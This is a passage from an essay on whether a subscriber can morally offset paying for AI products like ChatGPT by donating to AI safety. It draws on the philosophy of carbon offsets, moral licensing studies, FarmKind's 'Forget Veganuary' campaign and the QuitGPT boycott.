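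Barry and Cullity can condemn the shooter if people have a duty to make easy rescues, since the shooter should then have left the switch on without firing. But Meg can run her machine just as easily. Hill argues that if the shooter had a duty to dissolve the bullets, Meg had a duty to extract the toxin whether or not she went boating, so she fails the moralized baseline too. If neither had such a duty, both pass it. Barry and Cullity therefore cannot both keep their verdict on Meg and condemn the shooter for the risk.

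Nina can answer that a donation costs money, while flipping a switch costs nothing. That is a good answer if she has to give hundreds of dollars, but a much weaker one if $16 would do as much good as her subscription does harm, because saving at least three months of somebody's life for $16 is close to an easy rescue. The less an offset costs, the more likely she should have given the money anyway, in which case the donation can't also count as offsetting her subscription.

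## Wrongs that no donation can cancel

Even if Nina doesn't already owe the donation, and it removes as much risk as her subscription adds, it may not excuse her, because some acts seem impossible to offset. John and colleagues describe a case they call Arsonist's Indulgence. Marvin, who loves setting fires, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in poor countries safer. His donation prevents at least as many similar deaths, but he has still done something appalling.

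In 2007, a website called CheatNeutral offered to offset infidelity. *Morality by numbers* (Hulme, 2019) reports that, for £2.50, the site would pay someone else to stay faithful so that the customer could keep cheating with a clear conscience. The site was a spoof of the carbon-offset companies that were then growing fast, and it said that cheating adds to "the heartbreak, pain and jealousy in the atmosphere". The joke works because cheating wrongs a particular person, who gains nothing when a stranger behaves well. Elson, who defends carbon offsets, agrees that if Teresa pulls his cat's tail, she can't make up for it by paying a friend not to pull another cat's.

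Even minor wrongs can resist offsetting. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year, whose builder prevents 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere. Hardly anyone would object to that. Spitting in a stranger's face is a much smaller matter, but donating to a fund that stops other people from spitting wouldn't make it acceptable. Alexander concludes that people can offset making the world worse but not breaking a moral rule.

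### Indulgences and stigma

Critics often compare carbon offsets to indulgences. Until 1567, Catholics could give the Church money for an indulgence, which spared them divine punishment for their sins. *Offsetting Green Guilt*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about companies that offset nappies, weddings and funerals, reports the comparison. The philosopher Robert Goodin applied it to governments that charge for pollution, most fully in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994).

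According to Beder's summary of Goodin's objections in *Market Based Solutions* (1996), governments have no more right to sell permission to destroy what they don't own than the church had to sell God's forgiveness. Dirix et al. (2016) make the same point by saying that nobody can issue pardons on nature's behalf. Goodin also thought that a charge, unlike a fine, makes pollution look approved, especially when the permission continues year after year.

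Goodin's objection to the seller doesn't apply to a private donor like Nina, though, because nobody sells her a permit. The safety group that takes her $240 doesn't claim to forgive her, and she could pay OpenAI whether or not the group existed. Nina could still make a similar mistake by treating her donation as a pardon from the people she puts at risk, who haven't agreed to anything. Indulgences also spared people the punishment for past sins without making those sins permissible, so a subscriber who wants her donation to give her permission wants more than an indulgence provided.

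The philosopher Michael Sandel was more concerned that trading the right to pollute would remove the stigma from polluting and weaken the sense of shared sacrifice. When the United States insisted at the 1997 Kyoto climate talks that countries be allowed to trade this right, he objected that this was like letting people pay to litter. A rich hiker could throw a beer can into the Grand Canyon as long as he hired someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. He later softened his view, because everyone emits carbon dioxide by breathing and only the excess is objectionable. Dan Baras notes in *Carbon Offsetting* that these objections rest mainly on an empirical claim about how offsets affect people.

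Paying for AI carries little stigma for donations to reduce. Marcus wants a boycott, and he and others would like paying to carry more stigma, but they first have to show that it deserves more. The stigma argument can't establish this because it depends on the act already being wrong.

Another objection concerns the donor's character. *Uncommon Goods* (2010), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the usual criticisms of pollution markets miss what is wrong with voluntary offsets because they ignore the value of living virtuously. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann objects that people who offset only because it is cheap aren't reliably motivated to do what is right. Baras disagrees because choosing a cheap offset shows no lack of care if offsetting is otherwise fine. The objection is stronger for AI, because nobody knows how much an offset really costs. Suppose Nina gives $16, but would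 neither give more nor cancel her subscription if she learned that the true cost was $650. Then she cares about the danger only while it is cheap to do so. That is a flaw in her, but paying for the subscription and giving $16 isn't wrong if $16 really is enough.

### From a firework to arson

Many people want to allow carbon offsets and condemn Marvin. John and colleagues argue that nobody can do both without accepting something very implausible. Their proof concerns offsets that protect different people from the same kind of harm, and it shows that five principles can't all be true:

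- Minimal Offsetting: at least one otherwise wrong act becomes permissible with an offset of this kind.
- No Extreme Offsets: at least one wrong act stays wrong whatever the offset.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if someone can offset one act, they can also offset an act that is only negligibly worse, perhaps by giving more.
- Transitivity: comparisons of wrongness carry over, so if arson is no less wrong than assault, and assault is no less wrong than theft, then arson is no less wrong than theft.
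- Deontic Density: if one wrong act is noticeably worse than another, some possible act falls between them.

To see the conflict, suppose Rosa sets off a firework near a house where a family is asleep, with a one in a million chance of burning the house down with the family inside. Assume setting it off is wrong by itself, but Rosa can make it permissible by buying smoke alarms for other families, as Minimal Offsetting allows.

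A firework with a two in a million chance of burning down the house is only negligibly worse than the first, so by Non-Arbitrariness some donation can offset that too. The same goes for three in a million, then four, and so on. After 999,999 steps, the house is certain to burn, Rosa knows it, and she is no better than Marvin. So if a donation can offset the first firework, a donation can also offset arson, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

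Deontic Density is meant to supply the acts in the middle of the chain, and Transitivity ensures that many small increases in wrongness add up to a large one. Strictly speaking, Deontic Density is too weak to guarantee a chain of small steps. Suppose every wrong act scored strictly between 0 and 1 or strictly between 2 and 3. There would always be another act between any two, but no series of small steps could get from the lower group to the upper one. Rosa's fireworks avoid the problem because a million equal steps cover the whole distance.

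### Which principle to give up

John and colleagues would give up Minimal Offsetting and hold that no offset of this kind ever makes a wrong act permissible. They point out that people seldom accept such offsets outside a few familiar cases. For example, punching a colleague seems wrong even if the attacker then gives a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. They also suspect that people judge carbon offsets too leniently because the victims are anonymous and often poor or not yet born.

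They still think a passenger who has flown may be obliged to donate. In their view, people confuse thinking that the passenger should donate with thinking that a passenger who donates has done nothing wrong. This is a plausible mistake. Someone who breaks a promise should apologise, and we think better of them if they do, but it was still wrong to break the promise.

Amanda Askell, one of the three, had earlier allowed that people might be able to offset trivial wrongs. According to Slate Star Codex, she argued that offsetting serious wrongs would undermine useful norms, and that people who offset their wrongs usually have a much worse effect on the world than people who try to be as moral as they can. It troubled her that these reasons depended on facts that could have been otherwise. She also gave the example of someone who gives their sister a paper cut, then devotes their life to helping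 the world and saves thousands of people. Alexander says nearly everyone finds that acceptable, which seems to support Minimal Offsetting. But people may only mean that this person did far more good than harm, and the paper cut could still have been wrong. Alexander was less happy about giving a paper cut and preventing one elsewhere, which is much closer to how people offset carbon.

Giving up No Extreme Offsets would mean that a large enough donation could make Marvin's arson permissible, which John and colleagues consider absurd. Alexander would accept a murder that cured cancer forever, but that murder is needed to achieve the cure, whereas Marvin could have donated without burning anything.

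Transitivity is also hard to give up, at least in Rosa's case, since a greater chance of killing the family is plainly worse.

Rejecting Deontic Density means believing that wrong acts fall into groups with large gaps between them. For example, someone might think that people can offset an injury they only risked but not one they intended. John and colleagues reply that these groups would overlap, because someone who intended an injury but had strong excuses may have acted less wrongly than someone who was viciously reckless. They add that risk fills the gaps, because an act can have any chance, however small, of being a murder. They concede that absolutists, who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, could reject Density with little added difficulty for their view.

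The remaining principle is Non-Arbitrariness. If we reject it, a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety group might offset breaking a colleague's arm, while millions couldn't offset breaking it very slightly more brutally. This sounds ridiculous, but the required offset could rise steeply before the cut-off. Suppose Rosa must save 10 lives to offset a 90% chance of burning the house down, 100 lives for a 99% chance and 1,000 for 99.9%, while no number is enough if the fire is certain. The cut-off at certainty is still sharp, but just below it Rosa would already have to save more lives than anyone could. However, most people would put the limit far below 90%, and they would then need a reason for putting it there.

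Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, suggest a possible reason. They call someone morally indulgent who does something that would otherwise be wrong and makes up for it with an optional act that does more good than the bad act did harm. They think this can be permissible for someone who pollutes more than their fair share and then buys a large carbon offset, but it seems impermissible for someone who murders one person and saves two others. They explain the difference by asking whether everyone could act in the same way, a test that appears in several moral theories.

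A rule for everyone often needs a slightly arbitrary line. Countries set a voting age even though people's judgment barely changes on the day they reach it, and a rule about offsetting could likewise draw a line at some level of risk. A theory that judges acts by such rules therefore has a principled reason to reject Non-Arbitrariness.

Nina might pass the test too. If every Claude subscriber donated as much as they paid, they would give about $14 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, nearly eight times what outside funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. If that money could buy safety, people at risk might welcome a rule allowing subscriptions on those terms, though few would welcome one that let anyone kill them in return for saving two strangers.

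Baras also defends carbon offsets in another way, mainly against the comparison with stealing from one person and preventing a theft from another. Baras and Elson both argue that a thief can choose not to steal, whereas nobody can avoid changing whom the weather harms. This helps to distinguish the airline passenger from Marvin, who could easily have harmed nobody, but it doesn't affect Rosa's chain. It also doesn't help Nina much, because she can cancel her subscription.

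Nina has a better defence if she worries only about extinction, because her donation then protects the same people her subscription endangers. Suppose faulty wiring gives the sleeping family a 10% chance of dying in a fire, and Rosa repairs it instead of buying alarms for others. She can then offset at most a 10% risk, because there is no more risk to remove. The chain therefore stops well short of certain arson, so the proof doesn't cover Nina's donation. Protecting the same people still doesn't excuse everything, since most people would object if Rosa repaired the wiring and then took a 10% chance of burning the house down for fun.

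### What kind of act is a subscription?

Alexander argued that emitting carbon breaks no moral rule because there is no unspoken agreement against it and nobody loses trust in those who do it. The same is true of paying for ChatGPT, so on his view Nina may have made the world slightly more dangerous, but she has done nothing wrong that needs excusing. He thought eating meat was more complicated, because someone who eats it might be letting down fellow activists who are trying to establish a norm against it, and a donation wouldn't fully make up for that. Nina would be in this position if she had joined a boycott of OpenAI.

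A subscription may do more harm than a flight, though. John and colleagues calculate that a return flight from London to Thailand causes 0.0009 deaths on average, or about two weeks of lost life, and they assume that taking it for a holiday is wrong. The toy estimates for a year's subscription range from three person-months to 23 person-years of lost life, about 6 to 600 times as much. Anyone who agrees with them about the flight can't dismiss the subscription's harm as too small to matter unless those estimates are far too high.

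Nina could say that her money is replaceable, since OpenAI has millions of other customers and plenty of investors. Baras tests this kind of excuse with the example of a rich man who can buy a private jet and knows that somebody else will buy it if he doesn't. Baras thinks the man's personal involvement would make the purchase wrong. But the other buyer would pollute slightly less, so the man's purchase also makes things worse. In a fairer test, both buyers would pollute equally, and the case against buying the jet then seems weaker. Even so, Nina can't fully rely on this excuse. Unless OpenAI is short of computing capacity, nobody has to take her place when she cancels, and the company has one customer fewer.

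The case against a subscriber who offsets is that she pays for convenience while believing her payments help OpenAI recklessly build something that could kill everyone. The people at risk include children and people who have never used a chatbot, and nobody asked for their consent. A subscriber who has never heard of AI risk has a much better excuse, so the people most likely to offset are also the most to blame.

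The lack of consent is a serious objection to what the labs do, but less clearly an objection to a subscriber who fully offsets. Deigan thinks a bystander may swap equal weights on the villain's scale even if the victim has explicitly refused.

Nina's offset is far less certain than a swap of weights. Baras describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's argument that it is unfair to gamble with other people's safety as though they didn't mind risk. Some people reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and when we don't know how those affected feel about risk, she thinks we should be cautious on their behalf. Suppose a machine has a 51% chance of removing some greenhouse gas and a 49% chance of adding the same amount. On Buchak's view, nobody should switch it on, although Baras has no clear intuition about this case. By Buchak's reasoning, a donation that offsets a subscription only on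 average would also fall short.

### A small share of a grave wrong

If building superintelligence now is gravely wrong, everyone who helps pay for it might seem to be doing something gravely wrong too. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person complicit in a wrong. According to Baras's summary, Christopher Kutz emphasises the intention to do one's part in a harmful project, while Wieland and Van Oeveren emphasise adding to whatever causes the harm. On both views, people can act wrongly even if their help makes no difference to the outcome.

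A customer can be complicit on one of these accounts and innocent on another. Suppose Marvin runs a café and spends the takings on petrol for fires he sets. Hannah knows this but goes there every morning because it has the best coffee in town. Marvin already has more petrol than he can use, so her money changes nothing. If complicity requires intending to help, Hannah may be innocent, because she only wants coffee. If adding to the fund that pays for the fires is enough, she takes part in them. Most people would probably say that she should drink her coffee somewhere else, and that donating to the fire brigade doesn't make her visits any better.

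Still, Hannah isn't an arsonist. If every customer bore full responsibility for the wrong, one fire could make a thousand people as guilty as Marvin. Dividing the guilt equally doesn't work either, because Hannah's share would shrink whenever a new customer walked in, even if she did nothing differently. Her guilt seems to depend more on what she knows and how easily she could go elsewhere than on how many others drink there.

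OpenAI also differs from Marvin in not trying to kill anyone. A closer comparison is a café owner who spends his income on an ever larger boiler under the high street. He hopes to heat the whole town for free, but Hannah thinks there is a 10% chance it will explode. Buying his coffee no longer looks like supporting murder, and paying an engineer to fit a safety valve looks much more sensible than donating to the fire brigade did in Marvin's case. She still has a reason to go to another café, especially if its coffee is nearly as good.

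Baras holds a similar intermediate view. In one of his examples, many people are secretly adding toxin to a source of drinking water. He thinks adding none is significantly better than adding some and extracting the same amount, because anyone who adds toxin joins in a harmful scheme. But he also thinks that a person who extracts as much as they add owes the victims no compensation, though guilt would be fitting. He even prefers emitting carbon and offsetting it to not emitting at all, if offsetting leaves much less carbon in the air. On this view, involvement in a grave wrong counts against Nina, but a generous enough donation could outweigh it.

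### When a donation could make the difference

Elson raises the worry that carbon offsets are "either morally effective but not needed, or needed but not effective", although he defends them in the end. The same worry applies to AI offsets. If Nina's subscription was permissible, as Ladish would say, she doesn't need a donation to excuse it. If paying OpenAI is gravely wrong because it supports a company that gambles with everyone's lives, she is like Hannah in the arsonist's café, and a donation probably won't excuse her.

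A donation can make the subscription permissible only if it removes the reason that paying is wrong. The most likely reason is that Nina leaves other people in slightly more danger for her own convenience. Elson describes another in his "big bucket" model, where people act wrongly by adding more than their share to a dangerous total, even if their own addition harms nobody. Someone who takes out as much as they put in would then seem to have done nothing wrong. Elson finds it hard to see why a harmless addition would be wrong, but the model suits people who consider AI funding a shared danger and don't believe that their own $240 changes anything.

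An act can apparently be wrong and still be minor enough to offset. If a man walking his dog in a park at night leaves its mess on the grass, he does something wrong, though not gravely so. But if he can't find the mess in the dark and picks up another dog's from the same path, he seems to have done enough. He had no right to leave the park dirtier when cleaning up was so easy, and he has left it no dirtier. Nina's subscription could be like this if a modest donation reliably removes the same danger that she adds.

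The comparison gets worse as the contribution grows. At the rate that gave $16 for a $240 subscription, Anthropic could offset its entire spending, about $70 billion a year, for $4.7 billion. Hardly anyone who thinks the labs are risking human extinction would accept that this donation makes building superintelligence permissible. The LessWrong commenter who thought that nothing could offset creating a "world ender" was talking about lab employees, who help build the systems. A customer paying $20 a month can agree about the employees and still defend her own offset, because she neither decides what the lab builds nor does the work. But business customers and investors are more involved than she is and less involved than the lab's founders. As with Rosa's fireworks, it isn't obvious at what level of involvement offsetting stops being acceptable.

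Many subscribers won't know which kind of act theirs is. They can compare their options under each possibility:

| If paying the lab is | Pay only | Pay and donate | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wrong only because of the added danger | Wrong | Permissible if the offset works | Permissible |
| Wrong because it supports the lab | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

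Suppose Nina gives these possibilities chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. If she pays for the subscription without donating, she has a 40% chance of acting wrongly. A donation that works reduces this to 10%, and cancelling the subscription reduces it to zero. Elson reasons similarly about flying. He believes that flying and offsetting is just, but there are credible arguments that this is unjust and none that staying at home is, so he hesitates before buying a ticket.

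## How offsetting affects later behaviour and other people

Even if Nina's donation fully offsets this year's subscription, it could make her more willing to spend more on AI next year, or convince her friends that paying OpenAI is fine. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse after doing something that feels virtuous. Nobody has tested whether AI offsets have this effect, but researchers have looked for it among people who offset their electricity use.

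### Using more after offsetting

In 2007 the Californian utility PG&E began letting customers pay an extra quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which it spent on carbon projects meant to cancel the emissions from their electricity. Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, compared 748 households that joined between August 2008 and November 2009 with 13,449 that never did. Members paid an average of $1.35 a month. The higher price per kilowatt-hour gave them a small financial reason to use less electricity, but they used 1% to 3% more in the months after joining.

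This increase may not have lasted. Over the whole period after joining, members used about 0.6% more than expected, which is too little to distinguish from no change. They had also cut their use by about 4% in the six months before they joined, so a rise of 3% took them roughly back to where they started. Harding and Rapson think the offset led members to stop trying to save electricity, but they say they can't rule out that some households joined because they expected to use more. They also cite a 2012 study by Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh, in which households changed their behaviour after buying a small amount of green electricity but not after buying a larger amount.

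PG&E charged for the offset by the kilowatt-hour, so households also paid to offset any extra electricity they used. If a household's use rose by 3%, the programme still cut emissions as long as at least 3% of the credits represented real reductions. Most kinds of carbon project probably meet that threshold, though PG&E spent some of the money on preserving American forests, a kind of project with one of the worst records.

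A German experiment found a larger effect and gives better evidence of causation, because the researchers controlled who heard about the offset. *The behavioral response to a corporate carbon offset program* (Günther, Staake and colleagues, 2020) reports 9,999 observations of showering at a youth hostel over eight weeks. Guests who were told that the hostel was offsetting its emissions consumed 5.4% to 15.5% more in the shower than the control group. Guests who also saw a live reading of their consumption did not consume more.

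The hostel guests paid nothing extra for a long shower, and somebody else paid for the offset. Nina pays for her own, which might make her more careful. She also pays a flat subscription fee, so using ChatGPT more doesn't give OpenAI more money and may cost it some. Licensing would matter mainly if she moved to a more expensive plan or added a second subscription.

### Does a good deed license a bad one?

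Psychologists used to be fairly confident that doing something good makes people more likely to behave badly afterwards. In a well-known 2001 experiment, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. It also found that published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were passing over studies that failed to find the effect.

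Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, then repeated a random selection of these experiments online, testing 25 findings with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. In the original experiments, 73% of the findings had shown licensing, but only 8% did when repeated. In the repeats, 20% showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another, and 72% showed neither. All the cases of consistency came from studies of environmental behaviour or charitable giving, the subjects closest to offsetting.

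Licensing may still happen when other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for unpublished failures, they found an effect of about half a standard deviation when participants were observed and no effect when they weren't. They think this explains why so many online replications failed. People may relax after a good deed because others already think well of them. If so, a donation Nina keeps to herself carries little risk of licensing.

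Most of these experiments start with a good deed, whereas an offsetter usually starts with the harmful one. Ferguson (2024) combined studies of people who had done something bad and found that they did somewhat more good afterwards, by about 0.27 standard deviations. This fits a subscriber who feels uneasy about paying OpenAI and then donates, but it doesn't show whether the donation makes the next payment easier.

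### How much extra spending undoes a gift

Suppose Nina donates $240 to AI safety to offset a $240 AI subscription she would have kept anyway. If donating makes her feel better about AI and she buys more of it as a result, the extra spending could cancel the good her donation does. How much extra spending that would take depends on how much it actually costs to offset each dollar spent on AI.

| Donation that really offsets $240 of AI spending | Extra AI spending that would undo a $240 gift |
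|---|---|
| $16 | $3,600 a year |
| $102 | $565 a year |
| $209 | $276 a year |
| $240 | $240 a year |

If she increased her AI spending by 3%, the figure for PG&E's customers, she would spend another $7 a year. An increase of 15.5%, the top of the range in the hostel, would add $37. Even in the last row of the table, $37 would undo less than a sixth of her gift. But moving to a plan that costs $100 a month would add $960 a year, which would undo about a quarter of the gift in the first row and more than all of it in the others.

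The offset could also be the reason she subscribes at all. If she would otherwise have cancelled, the whole $240 subscription is extra spending, and a donation that exactly offsets it leaves the world no safer than if she had done neither. Some people seem to be in this position. Akash Kulgod, who had wondered whether it was ethical to pay for ChatGPT Plus, thanked Ladish for his post and said it was useful to see people offering "solutions". Ladish would probably count that as a success, since he wanted worried people to keep using these tools.

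A donor could avoid the problem by working out how much AI spending the gift covers and not exceeding it, but few people who buy offsets seem to think this way. Rodemeier (2024) ran an experiment with 255,000 customers of an online supermarket that sold carbon offsets. Customers bought fewer offsets when the price rose, but at first they ignored how much carbon each one removed. They became slightly more sensitive to the amount after seeing different amounts several times. A subscriber who behaved like these customers could feel as free to upgrade after giving $5 as after giving enough to cover their AI spending.

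### Forget Veganuary

The public can already offset eating meat through FarmKind, a platform that raises money for six charities working against factory farming. Its Compassion Calculator lets people set up a monthly donation to offset their diet. In 2025 FarmKind raised $3.35 million, or $13.27 for each dollar it spent. It estimates that the net gain was only $2.94 per dollar after accounting for what would have happened without it, so much of the money evidently came from people who would have given anyway.

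In January 2026 FarmKind ran a campaign called "Forget Veganuary", after the charity that asks people to try a vegan diet each January. FarmKind recruited three competitive eaters to talk about offsetting the harm of their meals. It planned to bait newspapers that enjoy mocking vegans, then use the attention to get on television and explain that people can help farm animals without changing what they eat. FarmKind's founders are both vegan and said they wanted Veganuary to succeed.

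The campaign attracted the newspaper coverage it was designed to provoke, but that coverage didn't always convey the point about donations. Donaldson (2025) covered the campaign for GB News under the headline *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign*, a reference to Toni Vernelli, who had moved from Veganuary to FarmKind. Veganuary's chief executive worried that the slogan would undermine both her charity and the case for changing your diet.

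Other animal advocates were harsher. One wrote in the forum thread *ClimateDoc's Shortform* that staging a fake meat-eating campaign felt dishonest, though they didn't doubt FarmKind's intentions. The podcast The Animal Turn mocked the idea of "turning ethics into a receipt". In *We Need Veganism Not Charity*, Wrenn accused such charities of becoming "agents of industry greenwashing initiatives". FarmKind apologised for not consulting more people, softened its website and backed away from controversy, and it thinks it got less coverage as a result.

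By 22 January the campaign had raised between $16,692 and $59,262, or between 82 cents and $3.27 for each dollar spent, depending on which donations FarmKind counts. FarmKind did not consider the result exciting. On the lower figure, the animal charities would have received more if FarmKind had given them the campaign's budget directly. These figures exclude any later gifts from the same donors and any gifts to Veganuary from people annoyed by the campaign.

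FarmKind has published no data on how many people gave up on changing their diet because of the campaign. It thinks the number is small, since most people aren't about to become vegan and a single headline is unlikely to sway those who are. It also cites research by Rethink Priorities, which found that people consider changing their diet much harder than donating. An offset could therefore plausibly attract people who would otherwise do nothing, but it could also attract people who would have changed their diet and are glad of an easier option.

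We can roughly estimate how many people the campaign could discourage from giving up chicken before it did more harm than good. In the earlier hypothetical case, a year's diet harms 25 birds and a donated dollar spares one. The lower total would then make up for about 8,000 people who would otherwise have given up chicken for a month, or about 670 who would have given it up for a year. This ignores the campaign's cost, and the real numbers of birds could be very different.

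The same comparison would apply to a campaign for AI offsets. If it takes $16 to offset a subscription, one new donor who gives $240 makes up for 15 people who would have cancelled but now keep paying and give nothing. If it takes $240, the same donation makes up for only one.

### Donating as a signal

Ladish hoped his announcement would help people coordinate. One person can't slow AI development alone, and people are more willing to make sacrifices if they can see that others will too. Donating $480 is stronger evidence of concern than saying you are worried, because someone who didn't care about the danger would be unlikely to give that much away. Ladish compared his commitment to being vegetarian, which may not be the most effective way to help animals but gives people something to organise around. He said he would notice if others made similar commitments.

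A dollar-for-dollar donation is a better signal than one calculated to match the harm. A $16 gift might offset the harm, but almost anyone could afford it, so it is weak evidence that the donor cares. One might also argue that people who contribute to a harm owe others a sign that they oppose it. If so, a donation that nobody hears about isn't enough, even if it fully offsets the harm.

However, if Rotella and colleagues are right about licensing, publicity also makes licensing likely. Suppose Nina tells her colleagues about her $240 donation and they admire her for it. She may then feel freer to buy the expensive plan than if she had donated quietly. She could reduce this risk by announcing a rule instead of a single gift, such as donating a dollar for every dollar she pays an AI company. Her colleagues would then expect her to give more if she upgraded.

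Peter Hartree didn't think the signal would work even on people who shared Ladish's worries. If someone told him they had made such a donation, he would first think they had "taken their eye off the ball", and then worry that they thought talking about ethical offsetting was a good idea. He advised people to allow for reactions like his before making small gestures for show. Hartree belonged to the audience that Ladish hoped to impress, so his reaction matters more than an outsider's would. But he was only one reader, and the post was fairly popular on the forum.

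Neel Nanda objected that worrying about tiny harms takes time and energy away from more important work. That is a good reason not to agonise over the ratio, but setting up a monthly donation in five minutes takes little of either. Nanda also doubted that a movement could grow by one person persuading another, because AI was changing too fast for that to matter. He seems to have been right about the slow growth, since hardly anyone has publicly followed Ladish's example.

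Offsets have been hard to sell, even with professional marketing. By 2010, PG&E had signed up about 30,000 of its 6 million potential customers, or one in 200. Harding and Rapson also describe an unpublished experiment in which one of them helped a utility send 50,000 letters urging customers to buy green power. Nobody signed up, and three people wrote back to complain.

### Does cancelling send a clearer message?

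OpenAI and its investors see Nina's monthly payment but not her donation. If she wants the company to know that she objects, cancelling works better, although OpenAI can't tell from a cancellation alone whether she left because of worries about extinction, the price or a better rival.

Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT tried to turn cancellations into a public protest. The historian Rutger Bregman urged Europeans to join in an Irish Examiner article, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* (2026). He reported that more than a million people had joined, including the actor Mark Ruffalo and the singer Katy Perry, and that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year. He argued that boycotts work when they have one target and ask for something easy, and that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds.

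Bregman supports the campaign, so his figures need some caution. The fall in market share took place over a year that mostly preceded the boycott, so competition probably explains much of it. The million may also include people who never paid, since the campaign asks free users to leave too. If all of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year, which is about 0.5% of its revenue at this autumn's rate and roughly 0.2% of what investors promised it in February alone.

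Bregman was protesting OpenAI's politics, not the risk of extinction. He complained that its president had given $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump, that the company had helped launch a lobbying effort against state AI laws, and that it had taken a Pentagon contract after Anthropic refused the government's terms. He uses AI every day and tells readers to switch to another product, which makes sense for a protest against one company. For Nina, who worries about AI development in general, moving her $240 to another lab might achieve very little.

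If she had cancelled that spring without explanation, people would probably have assumed she was protesting against Trump. A donation to an AI safety group makes her reason much clearer to anyone who hears about it, but far fewer people have heard of AI offsets than of QuitGPT. She would send the clearest message by cancelling, giving the $240 to AI safety and telling OpenAI and her friends why. If she keeps the subscription, she has to explain why she is paying a company she considers dangerous, and the Veganuary episode suggests many people would remember only that she pays.

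### Cover for a bigger budget

A company that announces an offset can influence more people than Nina can, including its own staff. Suppose the firm that spends $1 million a year on AI models donates $65,000 to AI safety, the amount needed if a subscription costs about $16 to offset, and tells everyone that it has offset its AI use. Managers who had doubts about the technology could then stop raising them, and staff could use it more freely, like the guests in the hostel.

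By the next year the firm is spending $3 million on AI but still donating $65,000, which covers only a third of the spending. The remaining $2 million is twice what was uncovered before the firm donated anything. The firm can keep advertising the donation on its website without mentioning the increase in spending. The University of Bamberg's *Sebastian Günther et al. publish article in Global Environmental Change* warns that corporate carbon offsets may weaken people's own efforts to cut back. It also notes how common these offsets have become, listing Lyft and the delivery company DPD among the companies offering climate-neutral services.

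The firm could also choose whichever ratio is convenient. Estimates of the donation it needs range from about $5,400 to $425,000, and no auditor would stop it from giving $5,400 and claiming a full offset. John and colleagues mention the worry that offsets "greenwash" harmful industries, but set it aside because they are asking whether the person who offsets acts wrongly. A firm that offsets might not be acting wrongly in its first year, but its offset could still make the industry look more respectable than it should.

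Labs could also use offsets to keep customers. Rodemeier found that shoppers would pay more to offset carbon when the supermarket shared the cost. If OpenAI offered to match each subscriber's $16 donation, some people who were about to cancel might stay, and the company would give up $16 to keep $240 a year. The extra $16 would do some good if it went to an independent group and OpenAI didn't cut its other safety spending to pay for it.

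A firm that wants its offset to be more than an excuse for its spending can tie the donation to that spending, as PG&E did with electricity. If it gave 6.5 cents for every dollar it spent on AI, the ratio that produced the $65,000 donation, it would give $195,000 when its spending reached $3 million. It could also show each team a running total of its AI spending, since a live reading was enough to stop the hostel's guests from using more. And it could publish its total AI spending alongside its donation, so that outsiders can see whether both are growing.
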